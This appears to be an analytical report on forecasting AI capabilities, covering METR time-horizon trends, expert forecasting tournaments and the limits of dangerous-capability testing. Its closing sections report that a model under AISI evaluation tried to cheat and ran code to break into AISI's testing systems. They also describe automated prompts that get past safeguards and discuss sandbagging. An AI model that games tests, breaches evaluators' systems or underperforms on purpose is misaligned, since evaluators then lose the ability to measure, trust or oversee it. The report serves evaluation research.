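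Pimpale and colleagues forecast an average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where 1 is the level of a human expert. In March, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the five tasks in 86% to 100% of attempts. METR counted passes and failures, so its result isn't directly comparable with an average score, but it gives no sign that the forecast was too optimistic. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted scores of 55% with simple elicitation and 66% with strong elicitation on the security test Cybench.

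The gap between 54% and 87% on SWE-bench comes from elicitation, and it is much larger than the typical back-test error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the forecasters' own simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. A forecaster who predicts the next model accurately but misjudges how well people will use it can still be off by 30 percentage points.

The forecast dates were much less certain than the forecast scores. The expected date for models to match the expert level on RE-Bench was around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is too wide for a developer to use in scheduling six months of work on safeguards.

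### The best result for a given amount of computing power

For safety, the best result anyone can get from a model matters more than the average. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best result for each amount of training compute as the score that 98% of finished models would not exceed. They used about 5,000 models with published scores and about 2,000 more that they tested themselves. They fitted these estimates to models from one period and checked them against models from the next.

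On four of six tests, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a loose margin, because at 96% twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended. Across all six tests, the share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power. Even the flat line did fairly well, partly because most of the test periods were only three months long.

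Mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects. A forecast that treated the early mathematics boundary as a limit for models of that size would have greatly underestimated later ones.

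Cyberattacks may behave more like mathematics than like general knowledge, though Zhang and colleagues did not test whether they do. Developers can train models on cyberattacks by trial and error, as they do with mathematics, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. Zhang and colleagues also checked the boundary only within the range of computing power that the earlier models covered, so its success there doesn't show that it would hold for a much larger model.

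### One time horizon and three growth rates

METR's time horizons are meant to measure AI progress in units people can understand. METR records or estimates how long each of about 230 tasks takes a skilled person, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

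In January, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It also published three estimates of how quickly horizons double, each using data from a different starting year. If the doubling time is d days, the forecast horizon after t days is 320 × 2^(t/d) minutes.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | After six months | After one year | After three years |
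|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 10 hours | 19 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14 hours | 37 hours | 1,770 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 22 hours | 93 hours | 28,000 hours |

With 2,000 working hours in a year, the forecasts for three years ahead range from about six weeks of work to 14 years.

The published error margins cover only a small part of this difference. For the middle rate, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which would give a horizon of 26 to 57 hours after a year. The top of that range is 2.2 times the bottom, while the fastest of the three rates gives a horizon 4.8 times as long as the slowest does. METR's interval reflects how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks and attempts, but not the possibility that the forecaster has chosen the wrong years.

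The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3, which affects a one-year forecast nearly as much as the choice of period does. The growth rate matters more in longer forecasts because an error in it compounds, while an error in the starting value stays proportionally the same. After three years, forecasts using the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of 110.

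Saks (2026), in *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published critique by a builder of automated trading systems, compares such forecasts with a mistake in finance. If a trader tries 200 strategies on past prices and reports the best one, it will look far better than it is. Forecasters who try several periods or curves and publish one have a similar problem. Saks proposes a formula for widening their intervals, and predicted that it would widen one well-known forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, and he openly reports that his prediction failed. Publishing the forecast for every reasonable period, as the table does, is simpler and lets the reader see how much the choice matters.

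The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. In January, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed the test.

### Why measurements have not settled the growth rate

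Claude Opus 4.6 did not settle which of the three rates is right. It came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the rates predicted horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours, closest to the fastest rate's prediction, but its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), so all three predictions were consistent with the result. The interval was wide mainly because the model could already do many of the longest tasks, which left METR with little evidence about its upper limit.

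METR's March analysis showed how much the estimate also depends on statistical choices. METR had found a mistake in its own method, a term in the calculation that made every fitted curve too shallow. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices:

- Using only the tasks it had kept private reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR asked Anthropic, which said that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.
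- Replacing the S-shaped curve with other plausible curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.
- Allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

The result was above the fastest prediction with all the tasks, but close to the slowest with only the private ones. METR still thinks the selection of tasks matters more than the statistical method, and most of the alternatives gave results within its original, very wide intervals.

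METR's estimate for day-long tasks depends partly on a model's mistakes in tasks that take a person a few minutes. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happened because the fitted curve has only two adjustable features, its midpoint and its steepness. Removing a few failures on very easy tasks lets the curve drop more steeply, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length.

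In November, METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The results include much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal, citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 110 days.

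If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is evidence against the slowest rate. The three rates predicted horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours by Astra's release in early September. The slowest rate is not quite ruled out, because it would give 33 hours if Opus 4.5's true horizon had been at the top of its interval. METR has changed its tasks again, so the old and new figures may not be fully comparable. The new result does not clearly favour either of the faster rates, since 110 days falls between 89 and 131.

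METR's trend also comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what models can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied. This is a good reason not to use METR's trend to forecast research ability in general. But four months is a very short record, so it would also be a mistake to extend the slower trend for three years.

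### When the process changes

The choice of which years to fit implies a claim about what causes progress. A forecaster who starts in 2019 assumes that whatever drove progress then still drives it at about the same rate, while one who starts in 2024 assumes that something changed around then and that the new process will last. Each trend fits the data chosen for it, so the fit can't show which assumption is right.

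It also can't show when growth will slow down. Suppose one quantity doubles with each new model, and another follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Levels off at 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 |

The two series differ by less than 7% in each of the first four values, and measurements as uncertain as METR's could not tell them apart. By the seventh value, one is more than 60% higher than the other. To predict the slowdown from the first four models, a forecaster would need a reason to expect a limit and an estimate of where it is.

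Some theories about the causes of recent progress imply that it will slow down, and others that it will speed up. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, has driven much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics. If growth has been fast because developers were devoting a rising share of their computing budget to reinforcement learning, it should slow once they can't raise that share much further. But Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is true and the effect grows, horizons could double even faster. Neither theory is precise enough to predict when the change would happen.

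Such changes have surprised researchers before. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to models that improved through more training on text, and warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Zhang and colleagues expect that a new training method could raise the best attainable score without more computing power. They would detect this when too many new models exceeded the old boundary, which would help them correct the forecast but would come too late to improve the original.

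### Forecasts for six months and three years

Over six months, a process change is less likely to ruin the forecast, and the uncertainty is large but manageable. The three growth rates in January's table gave horizons of 10 to 22 hours. Letting the starting value also vary across METR's interval widens the range to 5 to 51 hours. The forecaster could defend an estimate of about 16 hours, to within a factor of three. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, the third rung on the ladder of precision described earlier. The forecaster would need a track record, which they don't have, to call 5 and 51 hours bounds, the second rung. Back-tests may eventually provide one for tests whose results have followed a regular pattern.

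After three years, the same calculation gives anything from about 135 to 64,000 hours, or from three weeks of work to 32 years. That range is too wide to defend even a rough size, so the forecast drops to the fourth rung, the expected direction. The direction is fairly safe because developers continue to invest and a disappointing new model would not erase what earlier models had achieved. This applies only to the time horizon on tasks like METR's.

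A forecast on the fourth rung can still be useful if the decision threshold is low. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards when a model's horizon reaches one working month, or 167 hours. All three growth rates reach that threshold within three years, so a developer should expect to need the safeguards unless it has reason to think growth will nearly stop. The date is much harder to predict. From a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the fastest rate reaches 167 hours in February 2027 and the slowest in July 2028. If the safeguards take nine months to build, the developer had to begin in May 2026 under the first forecast and can wait until October 2027 under the second.

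## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Many capability forecasts rest on the judgement of AI experts or practised forecasters, because people can allow for things a fitted curve can't, such as a new training method or a company's reluctance to publish an alarming result. Researchers have begun to check how good that judgement is on questions whose answers are a few months or years away.

### How a group produces a forecast

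Survey researchers ask many people the same question, such as the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and usually report the median answer. Respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas tournament organisers score each forecast once they know the answer and reward accuracy. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus also keep scores, but people can join at any time and revise their forecasts as news arrives.

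Combining forecasts helps when people make different mistakes, but adding more people who share a wrong assumption does not. Suppose five people predict a model's test score as 40, 55, 60, 70 and 95, and the model scores 62. Their individual errors average 14 points, but the median forecast of 60 is off by only 2. If all five instead underestimate the model, with forecasts of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, the median is off by 22 points, the same as the average individual error.

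### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, partly to learn whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could change one another's minds. About half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

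Sarma and colleagues note that the experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about these risks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

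The rules of probability limit how much the answer to such a question can narrow the disagreement. Suppose both groups give a 5% chance to some warning sign before 2030. If it appears, a consistent sceptic can raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to at most 2.4% (0.12 / 0.05), because the original 0.12% already includes the risk of a catastrophe that follows the sign. If it doesn't appear, a consistent member of the concerned group can lower their estimate from 20% to no less than about 16% ((20 − 5) / 0.95). To agree, at least one group would have to conclude that its original estimate was badly reasoned, which is harder than updating on news.

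The tournament's short-term questions were easier to settle. By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
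| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the products of the two columns. But faster progress in language models could explain all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

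### What a short record proves

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

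The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. AI capability has not changed slowly, so a good score across all the questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

Short-term accuracy is even weaker evidence of skill at forecasting the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A government therefore could not settle the dispute about extinction by adopting the view of the most accurate short-term forecasters. The earlier calculations showed why scores on ordinary questions reveal little about skill with rare events, and forecasts of extinction also involve a different question and a longer timescale.

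More questions will resolve in 2030, but the results may do little to show which group forecasts better. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm this, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, which is almost no evidence either way.

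### Forecasts for 2025

One-year capability forecasts are closer to what developers need. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 did. Most had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

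| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

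These are fairly good forecasts of test scores, but the largest test-score error was in cybersecurity, where an underestimate is most dangerous. The trend forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues had similar errors, too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench.

The participants also forecast OpenAI's own risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that its model autonomy rating would do the same. Both rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, though participants had given that only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with weapons of these kinds. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting an increase, so their forecasts reflected the company's expected behaviour as well as its models' capabilities.

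A 30% forecast is not necessarily wrong if the event happens, and this one was high enough to be useful. A developer with a decision threshold of 2% should have prepared safeguards at a forecast of either 30% or 70%.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. One participant, who scored their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Someone who forecasts test scores well may still misjudge outcomes outside the tests, such as revenue.

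### A panel that forecasts every month

A forecast made once a year can go out of date before anyone scores it, so the Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the survey as a way to track these groups' beliefs quantitatively.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

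A reader pointed out in a comment on that post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved 5. The four best models at the time of the question had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Chance could account for part of the jump. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least 5 of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and several developers were testing models. But the question was about the best score anyone would achieve, so forecasters should have allowed for a lucky score.

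The panel was also cautious about time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

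Even the slowest of METR's three growth rates from the previous section would have given a higher forecast, with 1.5 hours in April growing to about 3.7 hours by December. Those rates are for tasks that models complete half the time, and growth could differ for tasks they complete 80% of the time, but the experts needed a reason to expect a slowdown. The superforecasters expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

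For the panel, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Someone who gave all of these answers would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). News reports that quote "2050" without the condition make the forecast sound earlier than it is.

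### What a change of wording can do

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals about the future. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. In 2016 their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, but 2047 in the 2023 survey, which Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

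The researchers also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines outperform people at every task, it is hard to see why any occupation should take another 69 years to become automatable. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date includes time for businesses to adopt the technology, but the question asks when automation would be feasible. More likely, people think of different obstacles when they imagine a whole job. Changing the question moved the date about five times as far as a year of AI progress did.

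Wording does not always have this effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. This shows the answer is stable across wordings, though respondents could give a stable answer without much evidence for it.

Analysts can also misread a question they wrote themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported one result from its panel as the probability of a scenario, but participants had predicted the share of panellists who would choose that scenario. The institute corrected this after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster might expect 30% of panellists to choose "rapid progress" because they think reality will fall between two scenarios and divide opinion, without believing there is a 30% chance of rapid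 progress.

### Forecasts that move

Median forecasts on Metaculus have moved further than those in the surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others, which can explain why its dates are earlier than the surveys' but not why they moved so far. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should do so now, so a shift of 37 years in about six years suggests that the 2020 forecasts were poor, though it doesn't show that the new date is right.

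Other forecasts moved the opposite way. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to the lead author's median when writing began. He adds that the scenario's details made it less likely to come true as a whole but allowed people to test specific claims.

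AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores the AI 2027 scenario's predictions by the pace of progress. If a quantity took twice as long as predicted to change by a given amount, its pace was 50%. Overall, progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation was behind. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase.

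The single figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged over categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%, and taking the median gives 84%. The group's published graph of time horizons also contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the line on the graph, but 104% as fast as the line the model should have produced.

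In the scenario, the takeover of AI research begins at the start of 2027. It would begin around the end of that year at 65% of the scenario's pace, and around May at 84%. The group's forecasts became later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. None of these scores tests the scenario's central claim, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, because the scenario places most of that acceleration after 2025, and accurate predictions of revenue and computing power would not show that it will follow.

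### Why forecasters disagree

Some disagreements disappear once people agree on terms. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, since a company may have an AGI system long before it changes the economy. Resolving their disagreement would take a more specific question rather than more data.

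Other forecasters disagree because they have seen different evidence. In the survey for 2025, some people predicting SWE-bench scores assumed the best score so far was 55%, while others knew that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. Showing everyone the latest result would fix this. Such disagreements are harder to fix when developers don't publish the evidence, such as how much of their own research AI does. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers share this evidence with regulators or a trusted group of independent evaluators.

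The most persistent disagreements are about how AI works and what its test scores mean. The two AI Futures forecasters named in the grading post use the same model and data, but one expects AI to automate coding fully in 2029 and the other in the early 2030s. Epoch AI describes a deeper split between Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AI will take decades to match human workers. They can expect similar test scores and still disagree, because Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence of progress towards that goal. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later, so a year of results did not show which group was right.

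Giving everyone the same evidence can isolate such disagreements. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical test results and asked them to predict what would follow from each. If two people's predictions differed, the difference could not be due to different information about the tests.

More data can reduce this kind of disagreement only if the two sides predict different results. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar tasks. People who think current methods are sufficient expect broad improvement, while sceptics expect failures outside familiar material. Economic data are less useful for now, because both sides can explain a small effect. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so a slow start is consistent with either a later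 transformation or lasting disappointment.

### How far RAND trusts the evidence

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues find that nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on AGI, because no AGI forecast has yet been resolved in a way that everyone accepts. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Independent researchers have also rarely tried to reproduce the influential models or look for coding errors, although the mistake in the *AI 2027* graph shows why such checks matter.

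Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a target, since every chipmaker expected its competitors to keep up. A forecast of rapid AI progress can similarly attract money and researchers. Forecasts of danger can instead make the predicted outcome less likely. If a forecast of misuse leads a developer to add safeguards that prevent an attack, the forecast may look wrong.

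Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to judge when AGI will arrive.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | May fail if training methods or tests change |
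| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions matter |
| Economic effects | Low | No agreement on how quickly AI will spread |

"Robustness" here means that a signal is consistent and comes from independent sources, not that it predicts dates accurately. The third rating looks too high. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five types of expert and also reports that all had moved their dates earlier, but it treats none of their forecasts as especially reliable. Survey respondents and Metaculus users see the same new models and read the same commentary, so their agreement is partly one signal counted several times. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters' shared social networks can produce correlated errors. Investment has a similar problem, because the companies spending the most also make some of the boldest predictions.

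The larger limitation for deployment decisions is that none of these signals shows whether a particular model can attack a well-protected system, so a developer who trusted all the high ratings might still not know which safeguards its next release needs.

### What recorded forecasts are good for

Without a recorded forecast, people usually rely on unrecorded opinions, which nobody can score. The evidence that tournaments do better is therefore indirect, and is mainly that participants forecast more accurately than the educated public. Trend extrapolation may do at least as well where a trend exists, but it can't be used for questions with no series of past values, such as whether OpenAI will raise a risk rating. For those questions, a group forecast may be the best estimate available.

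Recorded forecasts also show that experts underestimated AI test scores in both 2022 and late 2025. A developer that consults a similar panel should therefore compare the panel's answers with a simple trend, and ask for reasons if the panel expects slower progress than the trend.

The spread of answers can matter more than the median. The median expert expected the best LiveCodeBench Pro score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A developer that saw only the median might have decided it had years to prepare. Seeing the higher forecasts as well could have led it to ask what those forecasters expected to happen, and whether its safeguards would be ready if they were right.

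## Capability tests of existing models

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test the model's capabilities directly instead of relying on trends or opinions to predict them. These tests provide good evidence that a model has a dangerous capability but weak evidence that it lacks one.

### What a success and a failure show

A model can break into a system if some combination of prompt, tools and computing budget would get it to do so. Testers can prove this by finding one combination that works, which an attacker could find too. If they fail, they have shown only that the combinations they tried did not work. To prove that the model can't do it, they would have to rule out every combination, including those that use tools nobody has written yet.

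A model may pass a test without having the capability being tested, by finding the answer online or exploiting a fault in the test. Even if it passes without such shortcuts on a practice system, it may not succeed on a real one.

A failure can also be the testers' fault. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model persistently tried to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Its failure was not evidence that it lacked the skill, since any model would have failed.

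### Counting failures

Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. If p were higher, testers would see at least one success in n attempts more than 95% of the time.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes this allows in a million attempts |
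|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A million attempts is a lot for one attacker but not for all the users of a popular model combined. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts with no successes.

A few attempts can show that a model is able to do something without showing how often it succeeds. AISI builds simulated computer networks on which a model must carry out a long attack. By early May 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one from start to finish, according to AISI. In two sets of ten runs, AISI recorded 3 and 6 complete attacks. The 95% intervals for the true success rates are about 7–65% and 26–88%. Two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about 26% of such comparisons, so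 the gap between 3 and 6 doesn't establish that the true success rates differ.

That uncertainty matters less for deciding whether to release a model than for ranking models. Even if the true success rate is 7%, an attacker who tries ten times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

The bounds in the table also assume that nothing common to all the attempts prevents success. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task, and that a capable model would succeed on 20% of attempts. They also think there is a 10% chance that their harness has a flaw that makes success impossible. After 10 failures, the probability that the model is capable falls from 50% to about 16%. After 300 failures it is about 9%, and further failures would leave it there, because a capable model with a broken harness fails every time. At that point, the testers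 would learn more from checking the harness than from running more attempts.

### Weak tools and small budgets

Most harnesses work, but many are worse than what a determined user would build. AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks engineers could get the model to solve, or how much work that would take. Bugs can also stop an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task by itself) from solving tasks it otherwise could. These problems were serious enough that when several countries' institutes tested agents together in 2025, they mainly studied the testing methods rather than the models. According to AISI, earlier joint exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change the results.

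Testers also have to decide how long to let a model work. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, no matter how many runs they did.

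Token limits affect long tasks most because those tasks need more tokens. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. The newest models improved further with budgets above 100 million. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, so tests with small budgets are particularly misleading about cyber capabilities.

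The token budget can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. AISI estimated that the leading models complete hacking tasks of roughly 2 hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The growth trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A developer that always tests with the same small budget may therefore underestimate both its current model's capability and the rate of improvement.

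If testers raise the budget until scores stop rising, they need to check that the test harness did not cause the plateau before treating it as the model's limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores can level off because the harness limits the number of moves or the running time.

A generous test budget can look small a year after a model's release. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 and an attempt uses 30 million tokens, for a total of $150. If the price fell by 90%, the same $150 would pay for ten attempts. With a 7% success rate per attempt, an attacker's chance of at least one success would rise from 7% to about 52%, even though the model had not changed. Better harnesses would increase this chance further by raising the success rate of each attempt.

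### Refusals

A model can fail a capability test by refusing to attempt the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts of test runs found refusals and faults in tool use among the problems with test quality. Neither is good evidence that a model lacks the capability. A model that refuses to write an attack may be able to write one, and a user may find a way to make it do so.

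In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates prompts capable of getting past the strongest defences. A refusal therefore reflects a model's safeguards, and testers need to remove those safeguards to measure what the model can do. AISI can have developers switch off their filters for its cyber tests because it is a trusted testing partner. Outside researchers who can use only the public version may mistake good safeguards for low capability.

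### Deliberate failure and recognition of tests

A model may also deliberately do a task badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because someone trained it to hide an ability, or because it reasons that a high score would lead to restrictions. Repeated failures cannot rule out sandbagging, because the cause affects every attempt.

Successful sandbagging looks like inability, so it is hard to find out how common it is. In December 2025, AISI published results from an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting it. Further training on similar tasks may bring out abilities a model is hiding, since training rewards success whatever caused the earlier failures. But testers can't be sure that it has brought out all of them.

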